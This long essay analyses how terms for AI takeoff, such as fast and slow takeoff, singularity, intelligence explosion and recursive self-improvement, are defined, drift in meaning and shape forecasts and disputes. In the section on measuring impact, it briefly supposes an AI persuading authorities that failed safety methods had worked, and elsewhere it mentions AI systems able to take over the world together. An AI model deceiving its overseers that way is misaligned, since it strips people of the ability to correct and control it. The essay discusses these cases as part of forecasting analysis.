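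The last two columns differ in Kokotajlo's row because he thinks one project could get massively ahead without a sudden jump. Rice finds this combination "a little weird", because a project with a decisive advantage could probably produce a jump soon afterwards. Rice also doubts that the real disagreement is about clock time and output trends. Rice may be right about these five scenarios, but a government would still want to know whether it had a week or a decade.

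### What drives progress

A takeoff could be hard in Yudkowsky's 2001 sense without any self-improvement. For example, a model could go from human level to superintelligence in the last two days of an enormous training run for which people wrote all the code. If the model had instead rewritten its own training program on the first evening of those two days, the takeoff would be just as fast, and the only difference would be who did the work. Barnett notes that Yudkowsky later suggested that recursive self-improvement was not necessary for a hard takeoff.

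The difference affects which policies could slow the process down. A ban on using AI in AI research would stop the second history but not the first, which only a limit on computing power could prevent.

People and AI can both contribute to improving an AI system. Drexler describes a continuum where at one end the whole world works to improve a system, and at the other a single system improves only itself with almost no outside help. Most disputes over whether recursive self-improvement has begun are about how far along this continuum a company must be for the term to apply.

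### Jumps and continuous progress

Barnett defined a continuous takeoff as one that roughly matches what people would expect from extrapolating past progress. Some readers preferred "gradual" or "incremental", since a continuous mathematical function can still rise steeply. Barnett also acknowledged that the expectation depends on which part of the past one extrapolates. Someone extrapolating eighteenth-century growth would have missed the industrial revolution, but someone who looked at a longer history with several accelerations might have expected another acceleration.

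Continuous progress can be very fast. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares it to the face of Mount Everest, where no point is much higher than the point a millimetre away, but the slope is still dangerously steep to ski down.

Takeoffs of the same length can differ in continuity. If AGI takes twelve months to become superintelligence, developers might produce a slightly better model each month, or models might stay at human level for eleven months and jump in the twelfth. With gradual progress, safety researchers can find a fault while it is small and check whether it grows. With a sudden jump, they may learn little about the new system from their tests on human-level AI.

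### How long between two milestones

Bostrom measures takeoff from human-level AI, by which time the world may already have changed enormously. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, measured an earlier period, from when AI could readily automate 20 per cent of cognitive tasks to when it could readily automate all of them, with each task weighted by its economic value in 2020. A cognitive task is any part of a job that someone could do remotely or that the brain does, so even a plumber's work includes some.

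"Readily" means that organisations would find it profitable to adapt their work to the AI and could do so within a year if they made it a priority. "Automate" means that there are also enough computers to run enough copies of the AI to replace the people. If an AI could do every job but the world could run only ten copies of it, it would not be at 100 per cent.

Davidson called the 20 per cent figure fairly arbitrary. AI might reach 5 per cent through a few isolated successes, such as self-driving cars, and by 50 per cent it might already have transformed the economy. World output was about $100 trillion a year and roughly half went to workers, so automating a fifth of the work would be worth about $10 trillion. He considered measuring instead from the year when output grows by 5 per cent to the year when it grows by 30 per cent, which would be easier to observe, but bottlenecks might hold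 output back long after AI had become capable.

He estimated the length of the takeoff by dividing a distance by a speed. The distance is how much more effective compute people need to train the system at 100 per cent than the one at 20 per cent. His best guess was four factors of ten, though he thought anything from one to eight was plausible. In a simple model where AI gives no help, effective compute in the largest training run grows by about half a factor of ten a year, so

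takeoff time ≈ 4 / 0.5 = 8 years.

A more detailed model gave a period of about twelve years without help from AI and about five with it. Davidson then ran many simulations with different assumptions. The period was 2.9 years or less in half of them, under 0.8 years in a tenth, and more than 12.5 years in another tenth.

The result depends on which tasks one counts. If the 20 and 100 per cent refer only to tasks in software and hardware research, the median takeoff in the same simulations is 4.3 years instead of 2.9. Research may be easier to automate than the rest of the economy, in which case AI passes the 20 per cent mark sooner and the measured takeoff starts earlier. Two people could therefore report median takeoffs that differ by 1.4 years from the same simulations.

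Davidson also estimated the length of takeoff in Bostrom's sense, and expected superintelligence less than a year after AGI. He reasoned that AGI would increase the effort going into software research more than tenfold, and software efficiency was already doubling about once a year.

In the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a group of forecasters largely gave up the term "AGI" and replaced it with a ladder of milestones. The project's update of 16 August 2026, by Eli Lifland, Daniel Kokotajlo and Brendan Halstead, reworded the lowest of them. With that change, the ladder is:

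| Milestone | What the AI can do |
|---|---|
| Automated Coder | The leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than give up using AI for coding |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | Do all AI research, with judgement about experiments as good as the best human researcher's |
| Superintelligent AI Researcher | Surpass the best researcher at the company by twice as much as the best surpasses the median |
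| Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | Match or beat top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| Artificial superintelligence | Surpass the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks by twice as much as they surpass the median professional |

The gaps in the third and fifth rows are in standard deviations, a measure of how much people's abilities vary around the average. If the best researcher is three standard deviations above the median, the AI must be six above the best researcher, which is nine above the median.

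Under the 2025 model's test, TED-AI could fully automate 95 per cent of the remote jobs in the United States, given a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare. It would only have to do any tenth of those jobs at a time, using half of the country's AI computing power. Davidson's 100 per cent mark requires enough copies of the AI to do all the work. If chips were scarce, the world could therefore have TED-AI for years before his takeoff ended.

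Even with precise milestones, a forecaster has to say which two mark the start and end of takeoff. In December 2025 Lifland gave a 30 per cent chance that superintelligence would follow the Automated Coder within a year, and 60 per cent within three. In August 2026 Halstead measured takeoff from the Automated Coder to TED-AI, which is a smaller gain in capability. The August update also made its forecasts conditional on AI development going as fast as is technically feasible. They do not allow for governments slowing it down, so someone who expected a law to delay TED-AI by five years could still accept all of them.

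Forecasters who share milestones can disagree about facts. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, written in November 2026 after METR's report on Anthropic, Mowshowitz put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent and said this contradicted the AI Futures Project. By the end of 2027 it should be fairly clear whether one exists. But he also described AI that could fully automate AI research as "superintelligence", a word the project reserves for a milestone three steps higher.

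### Who leads and when it starts

The number of leading projects can vary even when the timeline is the same. If AGI becomes superintelligence in twelve months, three companies might get there together, or one might get there while the others are years behind. A pause would require all three companies to agree in the first case, but only one in the second. The single leader would also have more power than any of the three, since no rival could check it.

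One reader of Barnett's list split the case where several projects share the lead into two. In a "collective" takeoff, many systems advance together without competing in the short term, while in a "multipolar" takeoff they compete. The reader feared that this competition would leave few resources for people. Knowing only that no project is far ahead is therefore not enough to predict which kind of takeoff to expect.

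A lead matters more in a faster takeoff. Three developers who stay within three months of each other are nearly level if takeoff lasts ten years, but if it lasts a week, the first could finish before the others start.

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the forecast onset date earlier but barely changed the forecast speed. Kokotajlo moved his median date for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. Their medians for TED-AI also moved about a year and a half earlier, so the gap between the two milestones stayed nearly the same. A university planning to train safety researchers would have eighteen months less to do it, but a regulator who cared only about how fast events would go once they began would learn very little from the update.

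### How soon the wider world changes

Sarma's distinction between an AI's intelligence and its visible effects reappears in the slides *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* as "capabilities takeoff speed" and "impact takeoff speed". If two countries had identical AI but firms took six months to adopt it in one and eight years in the other, only the impact takeoff speed would differ. Impact should matter most to a worker deciding whether to retrain, and capability to someone guarding against a dangerous laboratory accident.

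Tobias Baumann proposed measuring AI's impact by how quickly autonomous AI's share of the world's economic activity rises. This avoids asking when AI reaches "human level", which he thought would happen in some fields long before others. One reader wondered how anyone could measure the share, since AI's makers might earn little from it if it became a cheap commodity, even while it did most of the work.

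Christiano's choice of world output is easier to apply, and he considered it a good barometer of AI's other effects, including military ones. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, disagreed. He argued that the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI, matters most. AI would bring about both economic growth and the point of no return, but perhaps through different abilities and after different delays. An AI that cost a million dollars a day to run might be superb at advising a political faction but far too expensive to replace office workers. It might bring about the point of no return without seizing power, if its makers' safety methods had failed and it persuaded the authorities that they had worked.

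Kokotajlo's historical example is European conquest. By 1700 European powers ruled much of the Americas and dominated the oceans, but the growth of world output only really picked up around 1850. In the comments on another copy of *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, a reader cited figures suggesting that growth was already speeding up by 1700, and recommended looking at individual countries. Kokotajlo agreed that output in the most advanced countries would be a better measure, but thought most of his objections applied to it too. Barnett gave him a stronger precedent, the finding by economists that steam engines, dynamos and computers required such costly reorganisation that they may have lowered output at first.

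The best reply is Christiano's, which Kokotajlo reports from a conversation, though it did not persuade him. Christiano argued that AI products take far less time to develop than earlier technologies did, so companies could put a system to work, and speed up the economy, in the months or years before a substantially better one existed. This is plausible for software, which a company can release to millions of customers in a day. It is less convincing for factories and hospitals, and it does not apply to a government that keeps its best AI secret.

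Kokotajlo proposed instead to call a takeoff slower the more it meets five conditions in the period before the point of no return: smaller failures give warning, the leading AI systems are diverse, many people are worried, progress is spread across many projects, and the world is already strange and changing fast. He described two cases in which his verdict and Christiano's differ:

- Weaker AI is making fortunes and alarming everyone, but new technology takes years to spread. People lose control before output speeds up, and growth then goes from 3 per cent a year to 300 without stopping at 30. Kokotajlo would call this slow and Christiano fast.
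- A government takes over the country's main computing centres and builds a human-level AI that costs $10,000 for each hour of thought. It soon neutralises its opponents, but it is too expensive to transform the economy at once, so output doubles in four years before it doubles in one. Kokotajlo would call this fast and Christiano slow.

He admitted that his definition lacked precise criteria, but he preferred a vague measure of the right thing to an exact measure of the wrong one. His definition also uses one word for several questions, since the third condition is about public opinion and the fourth is about who leads. His objection is strongest against using output to predict when people might lose control. Output is still a reasonable measure of how soon the economy changes, because it measures that directly.

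### One history under ten definitions

Consider a single invented history in which the main facts are not in dispute:

- January 2030: AI can do 20 per cent of cognitive tasks.
- January 2033: AI can do all AI research, and developers let it.
- July 2033: AI can do all cognitive tasks, which makes it AGI.
- July 2034: AI becomes superintelligent.
- World output doubles over the four years from 2031 to 2034, and first doubles within one year in 2036.
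- Three developers stay within three months of each other throughout.

The table shows how each definition classifies this history and three variants that each change one fact. In the first variant, a single developer is years ahead of everyone else. In the second, governments ban the use of AI outside the developers' own laboratories until 2040. In the third, people do all the research, but AI reaches every milestone on the same date as in the original history.

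| Definition | Original history | Single leader | Deployment banned | People do all the research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, takeoff | Moderate (1 year) | No change | No change | No change |
| Yudkowsky (2001), takeoff | Not hard | No change | No change | No change |
| Sarma, takeoff | Soft | No change | No change | No change |
| LessWrong, takeoff | Not hard, because several developers share it | Hard, if twelve months is abrupt enough | No change | No change |
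| Christiano, takeoff | Slow | No change | No verdict until the ban ends | No change |
| Davidson, 20 to 100 per cent | 3.5 years | No change | 3.5 years, if one ignores the law | No change |
| AI Futures Project, all AI research to superintelligence | 1.5 years | No change | No change | No change |
| Vinge (1993), singularity | Yes, by July 2034 | No change | No change | No change |
| Chan and colleagues, intelligence explosion | Undecided | No change | No change | No |
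| Favaro and Clark, recursive self-improvement | Yes, from 2033 | No change | No change | No |

In the original history, "moderate", "slow", "soft" and "not hard" all describe the same events. The durations of 1, 1.5 and 3.5 years are also consistent, because they have different endpoints. Davidson could classify the takeoff in July 2033 and Bostrom a year later, but Christiano would have to wait until the end of 2034, when the four-year doubling was complete.

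The dates in the original history are not enough to apply Chan and colleagues' definition, which requires knowing how long the same progress would have taken without AI.

If power passed from three companies to one, only the verdict under LessWrong's definition would change, because no other definition in the table has a condition about locality. The shift would also remove one of the conditions that Kokotajlo associates with a slower takeoff.

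The ban affects Christiano's verdict most. World output might keep growing at 3 per cent a year, doubling about every 23 years. If the ban ended in 2040 and output then doubled within a year, the takeoff would count as fast, even though AI had developed exactly as before. Such restrictions are plausible. *Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of "slow takeoff"* mentions people who expect governments to stop AI from transforming fields such as housing and medicine unless it is politically revolutionary, and suggests that such a world may need a new term.

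The ban also shows that Davidson's measure is ambiguous. AI can "readily" automate a task only if doing so is profitable, and heavy fines would make automation unprofitable. Under a literal reading, AI could therefore readily automate almost nothing until 2040. If the measure assumes ordinary laws, the answer is still 3.5 years.

When people do all the research, the verdicts on recursive self-improvement and the intelligence explosion become "no", but the takeoff verdicts don't change, because those definitions describe how long events take or how output responds, whatever the cause. The verdicts on the AI Futures milestones also stay the same, because the milestones describe what an AI could do, whether or not anyone lets it.

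Moving every date ten years later would not change any of the labels or durations. None of the definitions determines whether capability jumped, and the invented history, despite its many dates, leaves this open. AI might have improved a little each month between July 2033 and July 2034, or not at all until the last week.

### Vague milestones and linked answers

Dated milestones can replace the labels, but the milestones are also somewhat vague. AI Impacts calls the criteria for when a takeoff has occurred "generally ambiguous". Davidson acknowledges that it will be hard to measure what percentage of tasks AI can perform, that the economy keeps creating new tasks, and that the percentage depends on how much people are willing to pay for the AI's work. The AI Futures Project's definition of superintelligence compares AI with the median professional in an imaginary population where everyone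 who took the SAT, an American college entrance exam, has trained for the job.

Small uncertainties about when milestones occurred can change how a takeoff is classified. In the invented history, if observers can date AGI and superintelligence only to within six months either way, the one-year gap between them could be anywhere from zero to two years. The takeoff could then be fast or moderate by Bostrom's definitions. If the 20 per cent mark is also uncertain by a year either way, Davidson's 3.5 years could be anywhere from two to five.

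Each of the six answers can vary alone, but they are also correlated. In Davidson's model, if AGI is easier to build than expected, it arrives earlier and takeoff is shorter, because less effective compute separates the 20 per cent system from the 100 per cent one. The AI Futures Project's 2025 model has a similar link. In 17 per cent of all its simulations, and 35 per cent of those that automated coding in 2027, each doubling of AI's contribution to research came much faster than the last, at least as fast as in the project's previous model. Kokotajlo was not sure the link was real. He suggested that if AGI comes late, so much computing power may have accumulated by then that takeoff is extremely fast.

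The hypothetical history in which people do all the research is possible but unlikely. In Davidson's best-guess case, removing AI's help stretched the takeoff from about five years to twelve, so human researchers would need some other way to speed up their work to keep to the same dates. A ban on deployment would probably also slow research, since developers pay for computers partly with revenue from customers.

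Forecasters who answer the questions separately can go wrong when they combine the answers. Suppose one gives a 30 per cent chance to a takeoff of less than a month and a 30 per cent chance to a single leader. If these were independent, the chance of both would be 9 per cent. But if a takeoff that short produces a single leader 70 per cent of the time, the chance of both is 21 per cent.

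## Why the meanings drift

People still use the old, disputed terms, and the meanings keep changing, even though they could ask what drives AI progress, how long it takes and who leads without them. There are at least five possible reasons: early authors packed several claims into one word, some words acquired a bad reputation, people merged terms when retelling the ideas, companies found the terms useful in business, and the metaphors misled readers. These explanations are compatible, and none accounts for all of the drift.

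### Claims that came in bundles

Vinge's singularity combined three claims: people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, the human era would end shortly afterwards, and the old models would then fail. Later authors often kept only part of this, as the dated quotations in *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) show. Two later definitions, for example, do not require superhuman intelligence. In 2008 Hanson defined a singularity as an overwhelming departure from past trends, and thought the world economy might then double every week to every month. In 2021 the economist William Nordhaus defined it as the time when economic growth passes 20 per cent a year.

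The two economists' singularities also differ in size. An economy that doubles every month grows about 4,000-fold in a year, while Nordhaus's threshold is growth of 20 per cent a year. At that rate output doubles in 3.8 years, so Nordhaus's threshold for a singularity is almost the same as the growth rate Christiano requires for a slow takeoff.

Christiano's definition of takeoff also combined two ideas, continuity and locality. He first contrasted "a breakthrough within a small group" with a continuous acceleration spread across the economy or a large firm, but the test he then gave measures only world output. People may therefore mean different things by "slow takeoff" depending on whether they remember the description or the test.

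The meaning of "recursive self-improvement" has split in a similar way. Yudkowsky's seed AI was supposed to understand, modify and recursively improve itself. According to a research note by METR (2026), some people, including Musk and the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, now use the term for any feedback from AI models to better models. Others reserve it for feedback strong enough to cause super-exponential growth, or for full autonomy. Clark has used the term in two senses, distinguishing in his newsletter between a "maximalist" version, in which an AI designs its own successor, and a "prosaic" one, in which AI companies' productivity starts to compound.

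This explains how words lose conditions, but they have also gained them. Ulam's sentence committed nobody to much until Vinge added superhuman intelligence, and Chan and colleagues added a speed to Good's explosion. A term's meaning can also change when it never combined several conditions. In 2021 Davidson used "explosive growth" for growth above 30 per cent a year. In 2026 he and three co-authors used "explosive" for super-exponential growth. An economy that grows at a steady 35 per cent a year is explosive only in the earlier sense. If growth instead started at 2 per cent and rose by a hundredth of a percentage point each year, it would be explosive in the later sense from the start but would take centuries to become explosive in the earlier sense.

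### Words with a bad reputation

Writers may also have dropped "singularity" because it put off the people they wanted to reach. Bostrom may be an example. In the passage of *Superintelligence* that Cunningham quotes, Bostrom describes how "recursive self-improvement" could lead to an "intelligence explosion" and "radical superintelligence", and he does not mention a singularity. The passage does not show why he chose those terms.

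The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, where Yudkowsky worked, is a better documented case. A 2012 LessWrong post, *Suggest alternate names for the “Singularity Institute”*, proposed that the institute consider a new name if "singularity" was keeping away people it particularly wanted to reach. The suggestions included the Center for AI Safety and the I.J. Good Institute. The post described a change within the next year as very unlikely.

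In January 2013 the institute renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It said the change was meant to stop people confusing it with Singularity University, which had acquired its conference, the Singularity Summit, the month before (MIRI, 2013). The institute had agreed to take a new name as part of that deal. The announcement said that staff and supporters had positive associations with the old name, but that researchers might feel awkward working somewhere whose name sounded too narrow or "partisan", so reputation may have influenced the choice of the new name.

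That confusion arose partly because the meaning of "singularity" had drifted. Kurzweil, who had co-founded Singularity University, used the word for the outcome of smooth curves of progress, while Yudkowsky's institute used it for an intelligence explosion.

Reputation also explains why people switch words better than it explains why a word changes its meaning. It might affect meaning indirectly, because if the people who define a word most carefully stop using it, the remaining users decide what it means. This fits the history of "singularity", which safety researchers had largely abandoned before company executives took it up. But nobody has shown that the executives would have used it differently if the researchers had kept it.

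### Retelling

Journalists have given several of the terms nearly the same definition. In June 2025, *Past the event horizon?* (Kahn, 2025), published in Fortune, said that "takeoff" refers to "the moment AI begins to self-improve", and a caption in the article explained "event horizon" in the same way. Thirteen months later, ABC News used that explanation for "singularity". That same week, Shivam did so too in Business Standard, and credited the idea to Good. Bostrom's takeoff is a period, and it could happen even if people did all the research, but someone who read all three articles would reasonably conclude that the terms are synonyms.

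Retelling has changed older ideas too. Good wrote about machines that design better machines. *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, credits him with the idea that a machine could "improve its own design". This turns a series of machines into one machine that edits itself, which is closer to Yudkowsky's seed AI. The Korean newspaper Kyunghyang Shinmun gives two definitions of recursive self-improvement in one article. It first describes a loop in which AI makes better AI and so speeds up research, and later says the AI must improve itself without human intervention.

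Quillette (2024) merges the terms most thoroughly. Its article marking ten years of Bostrom's book says superintelligence is "also known as" the singularity, strong AI, AGI and artificial superintelligence. Bostrom classifies takeoffs as fast, moderate or slow by how long it takes to get from AGI to superintelligence, so his categories would be meaningless if the two were the same thing.

But specialists were merging the terms for years before journalists did, as Yudkowsky's complaint about "Singularity paste" and the habits of LessWrong's own users show. Altman wrote, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started", so Kahn had good reason to treat the two as one event. Some reporters also preserve distinctions that their sources blur. Shivam, for example, pointed out that Huang, Hassabis, Altman and Musk were using the same vocabulary to describe different positions.

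### Commercial use

Recursive self-improvement is now a business. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, lists four young companies in the field: Recursive, Ricursive Intelligence, Mirendil and Discovery Loop. Kyunghyang Shinmun reports that Recursive, led by Richard Socher, raised $650 million in May 2026 from investors including the chipmakers Nvidia and AMD. Large companies also use the term to explain their spending. Efrati reports in *Google DeepMind Exec Says Unprecedented Capex Is Actually a Bet On ‘RSI’* that Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, Jasjeet Sekhon, called recursive self-improvement a "key part of the investment thesis".

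Some of this use may be very loose. According to Kyunghyang Shinmun, the technology site TechCrunch complained in May 2026 that companies had no common standard and were presenting even ordinary coding automation as recursive self-improvement. Whether they were wrong depends on the definition. If an AI company's engineers use a coding tool to build their next model, the tool contributes to better AI, which is enough for Ord's broad sense but not nearly enough for Favaro and Clark's strict one. So even if nobody lied, an investor who had the strict sense in mind could believe they were funding something quite different from what the company was building.

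Companies' use of the term is well documented, but their motives are harder to establish. Kyunghyang Shinmun suggests that people who promote AI and people who warn about it both bend the term to their purposes, and that technology companies always need something new to show investors. This is plausible, but it is inferred from how they behave. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, saw "some marketing" in the discussion of recursive self-improvement, but also "a lot of very sincere beliefs" at Anthropic. Conitzer doubts that a company would market a product by saying how much damage it could do. His point is weaker when the company is marketing to investors, who may take a warning about an extremely powerful product as a reason to invest.

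Anthropic's choice of definition is better evidence against a purely commercial explanation. In June 2026 Favaro and Clark used the strictest sense of "recursive self-improvement" and wrote that the company was "not there yet". If they had only wanted to impress investors, they could have used the loose sense and announced that recursive self-improvement had arrived.

### What the metaphors suggest

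The words also carry images that influence people who have never seen a definition. "Explosion" suggests something sudden, although an intelligence explosion that also needs new chip factories could take years. The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* reinforces the image of suddenness by quoting Bostrom's comparison of humanity to small children playing with a bomb. Der Spiegel (2026) explains "foom" as onomatopoeia, and such a short sound also suggests speed.

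"Horizon" suggests that nobody can see what lies ahead, even when a speaker only means there is no going back. "Takeoff" suggests the instant an aircraft leaves the runway, which may be why Kahn defined it as a moment. "Takeoff speed" adds to the confusion because pilots use it for how fast the aircraft is moving at that instant, while most writers on AI use it for how long the whole transition lasts.

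The metaphors have hardly changed, however, so they can't explain why the definitions have. The image of an explosion was the same in 1959 as in 2026, but Good's explosion needs an ultraintelligent machine and Chan's does not. People also get used to metaphors and stop drawing conclusions from them. They speak of the population explosion of the twentieth century, which took decades, and the Cambrian explosion, in which most major animal groups appeared over millions of years. Vinge likewise described a soft takeoff that lasted years. The images probably matter more to newcomers than to the people who write the definitions.

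### Replacements for "fast" and "slow"

Since the problem is well known, people have tried to fix it by proposing better words. Raemon's complaint about "slow", in *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”*, came with a poll of alternatives, and commenters suggested more. Each captures something, but none does the work of all the others:

| Proposed terms | What they describe | What they leave out |
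|---|---|---|
| Smooth or sharp | Whether capability jumps | How long the takeoff lasts |
| Continuous or discontinuous | Whether progress breaks with its earlier course | How long the takeoff lasts |
| Long or short duration | Time between two levels of AI | The levels themselves, and whether capability jumps |
| Economic or atomic | Whether the economy is transformed before AI can take over completely | How long either process takes |
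| Concentrated or distributed | Whether one project or many gain the power | Speed and onset date |
| Days-long, months-long or years-long | Time, to the nearest unit | Where the measurement starts and ends |

Commenters also objected to the words' connotations. One worried that "smooth" sounded pleasant. Another thought that "soft", "smooth" and "gradual" all suggest that ordinary people would have time to understand events and keep control, though a smooth takeoff might look very abrupt to them. "Smooth" also reminds people of scaling laws, which describe how AI models improve predictably with more computing power, but steady improvement on a benchmark doesn't show when a model will become useful enough to transform the economy.

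Raemon would have accepted "continuous" and "discontinuous" but expected people to find them too long. A commenter objected that the pair doesn't separate the cases cleanly, because even explosive self-improvement happens in increments from the AI's point of view. "Long" and "short" are easy to say, but people already talk about long and short timelines, and "takeoff" and "timelines" are similar enough that listeners would mix them up.

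"Hard" and "soft" have the advantage of being older, and Raemon was willing to use them. But one commenter had always taken "soft takeoff" to mean that AI develops as part of the wider economy, while others thought it described how long takeoff lasts. Returning to those terms would restore the old ambiguity about locality.

"Fast" and "slow" are popular partly because they are vague. People can use them to talk about duration, continuity and economic impact at once. A precise replacement refers to only one of these, so people who want to discuss the others keep using the old words. One commenter asked instead for a start, an end and a number. He cared most about the time between "wakeup", when senior officials first grasp that very powerful AI is coming, and the first set of AI systems that could take over the world together if they wanted to. A government would need to know about this interval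 because that is when unusual political action first becomes possible. But he admitted that both ends were vague, since they depend on who is in office and how well institutions can resist.

Nobody can make other people adopt a new word, and until most people do, even a better word is another term to explain. Raemon proposed "smooth" and "sharp" in response to Christiano. Years later, when a commenter told him that anyone who wanted to change the vocabulary should have settled on one option, he replied that the last time he worried about that, he ended up not writing the post at all.

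### A new term for each paper

Researchers can define a technical term for a single paper without having to persuade everyone else to adopt it. Cunningham and colleagues did this with "self-sustaining acceleration". METR explains that they decided not to use "recursive self-improvement" in a technical sense because its conflicting definitions had caused so much confusion. They still put the old term in their title, presumably so that interested readers could find the paper. They also added to the drift by giving "intelligence explosion" a new meaning, infinite capability in finite time.

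Other papers have introduced their own terms. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) defines "recursive gain", which is positive when a system helps build a successor that can make a similar improvement of its own with less work, or a bigger one with the same resources. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) distinguishes between "local improvement", which lasts for one episode; "persistent system adaptation", which carries over into later use; and "recursive development", which changes how the system generates, tests or accepts later updates. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) uses "autonomous recursive self-improvement" when AI does much of the work with limited human direction, and requires authors who use the term to specify how much people are involved and where.

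The Darwin Gödel Machine shows how these terms fit together. Kahn reports that after 80 rounds of modifying its own code, its score on a coding benchmark had risen from 20 to 50 per cent. The changes lasted, so this is at least persistent system adaptation. It is recursive development only if the changes affected how the system makes or tests later ones. The scores alone can't establish recursive gain, which would require each improvement to take less work than the last. How autonomous the system is depends on how much weight one gives to the people who chose the benchmark. These questions are all useful, but a reader has to learn three separate vocabularies to ask them.

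Cunningham charted which publications used which terms and found that most of the terms never appeared again after they were coined. Even terms that catch on can drift. In 2025 Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson introduced "ASARA", short for AI Systems for AI R&D Automation, for AI that could substitute for any remote research worker at a leading AI company. The same year, Davidson and Tom Houlden defined it as AI that could replace each researcher with 30 equally capable systems, each thinking 30 times as fast as a human. An AI that merely matched each researcher would satisfy the first definition, but the second requires 900 times as much thinking.

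Familiarity also helps imprecise terms stay in use. Genewein and colleagues observe that "recursive auto-improvement" would be just as good a name for what they describe, but they keep the usual one. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) surveyed 1,250 papers and complained that words such as "self-refine", "self-play" and "self-evolve" conflate "fundamentally different ambitions", but they also kept the usual term in their title, *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*.

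A small group can at least agree on a meaning by talking. In October 2026, at an event held by the AI safety non-profit FAR.AI, Conitzer joined a working group that tried to list the conditions under which it would make sense to proceed with recursive self-improvement. The members soon realised that they had to define the term, including whether it still applied if people did some of the steps, or if they only supplied hardware and approved the AI's proposals. The conditions they suggested ranged from fixing weaknesses in computer security to ensuring that AI would not take over most of the universe with space probes. Conitzer came to think that the members disagreed less about the definition than about what would happen once the process began.

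## What the ambiguity does to arguments about timelines and risk

Conitzer thought the members of his working group disagreed about more than the definition of "recursive self-improvement". They could have tested this by avoiding the term for a while. If they still disagreed, no definition would have settled the argument, and they would have needed evidence.

### Chalmers's test

Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes* (2011), calls a dispute verbal when it arises entirely from a disagreement about what a word means. He borrows an example from William James, in which a man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk moves too, always keeping the trunk between them. The dispute is over whether the man goes round the squirrel. He does if "going round" means being north of it, then east, south and west, but not if it means being in front of it, then beside it, then behind it, because the squirrel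 faces him the whole time. People who accept both answers have no disagreement left.

People often can't define their own words this neatly, so Chalmers proposed a "method of elimination" that doesn't require them to:

1. Ban the disputed word and its undisputed synonyms.
2. Look for a sentence in the remaining vocabulary that the parties still disagree about, and that is part of their original dispute.
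3. If there is one, the dispute is at least partly about something other than words. If there is none, it is wholly verbal.

The second step keeps people from changing the subject. Roughly, a sentence is part of the original dispute if agreeing that it is true, or agreeing that it is false, would lead reasonable people to agree on the original question too. Two astronomers who argue about whether Pluto is a planet may also disagree about taxes, but settling the tax question would not settle the one about Pluto.

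The result applies only to the particular people arguing, since two people may be arguing about a word while two others, using the same sentence, disagree about the world. The test also has an exception, because banning "good" from a language with no other moral word would make moral disputes impossible to state, even though they would still be real. Chalmers adds that agreement can also be verbal, as when two people accept the same sentence only because they understand it differently.

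### A dispute that dissolves

In 2026 Anthropic's leaders appeared to contradict each other about whether recursive self-improvement (RSI) had begun. Chalmers suggests replacing a term with numbered versions when people disagree about what it refers to. Here, RSI₁ could mean AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI, and RSI₂ could mean an AI's ability to design its successor by itself.

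Amodei claimed that RSI₁ was happening, while Favaro and Clark denied only RSI₂, so the two statements do not conflict.

By contrast, Amodei would disagree about RSI₁ itself with a sceptic who thinks that AI tools have not sped up research at all. Only evidence about the pace of research could settle that disagreement.

### A dispute that survives

In April 2025, two groups published widely read and very different accounts of the future of AI. *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Lifland, Thomas Larsen and others, is a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and goes from roughly AGI to superintelligence within a year. In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to bring gradual change, as electricity and the internet did.

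Members of both groups later wrote down what they agreed on in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025). It first defines "strong AGI", because different uses of the term had caused "substantial confusion". The definition is something like "humans in the cloud", meaning AI that learns, adapts, works on its own and coordinates at least as well as top humans, and can do virtually everything people can, faster and more cheaply.

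With that meaning fixed, the two sides agreed on a surprising amount. They thought that AI would be a normal technology until strong AGI existed, and that strong AGI would not be normal if developers built and deployed it within the next decade. They thought AI might beat human experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, but none of them would be very surprised if AI still could not reliably book a flight to Paris on an ordinary website at the end of 2029.

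They also agreed that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, though the *AI 2027* team agreed "only barely". Kokotajlo's median date was 2030, Larsen's 2033 and Lifland's 2035. These dates are a year old, and Kokotajlo and Lifland have since moved their forecasts for related milestones earlier.

The agreement had grown out of a two-day workshop in July 2025, where participants looked for strongly held disagreements about the near future and could not find any. Their remaining disagreements concern what happens later, and why:

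| Question | *AI 2027* authors | Kapoor and Narayanan |
|---|---|---|
| Can developers create strong AGI in the laboratory? | Probably, within about ten years | No, it needs feedback from the real world, which limits the pace |
| What happens when AI automates AI research? | Capabilities rise very quickly | Outside bottlenecks, such as a lack of real-world data, hold progress back |
| Do high benchmark scores mean that AI can replace workers? | There is an important gap, but some scores are good evidence about automating AI research | Often not, and people will outperform the best AI at many jobs for at least 50 years |
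| Can other controls make up for AI that does not share human aims? | For weaker systems, but probably not for increasingly superhuman ones | They will help to manage the effects |

Applying Chalmers's test here means banning the terms "AGI", "superintelligence", "recursive self-improvement", "intelligence explosion" and "normal". Without them, the two sides still disagree about whether, once AI systems do all the research at an AI company, they will within a few years do nearly every job better and more cheaply than people.

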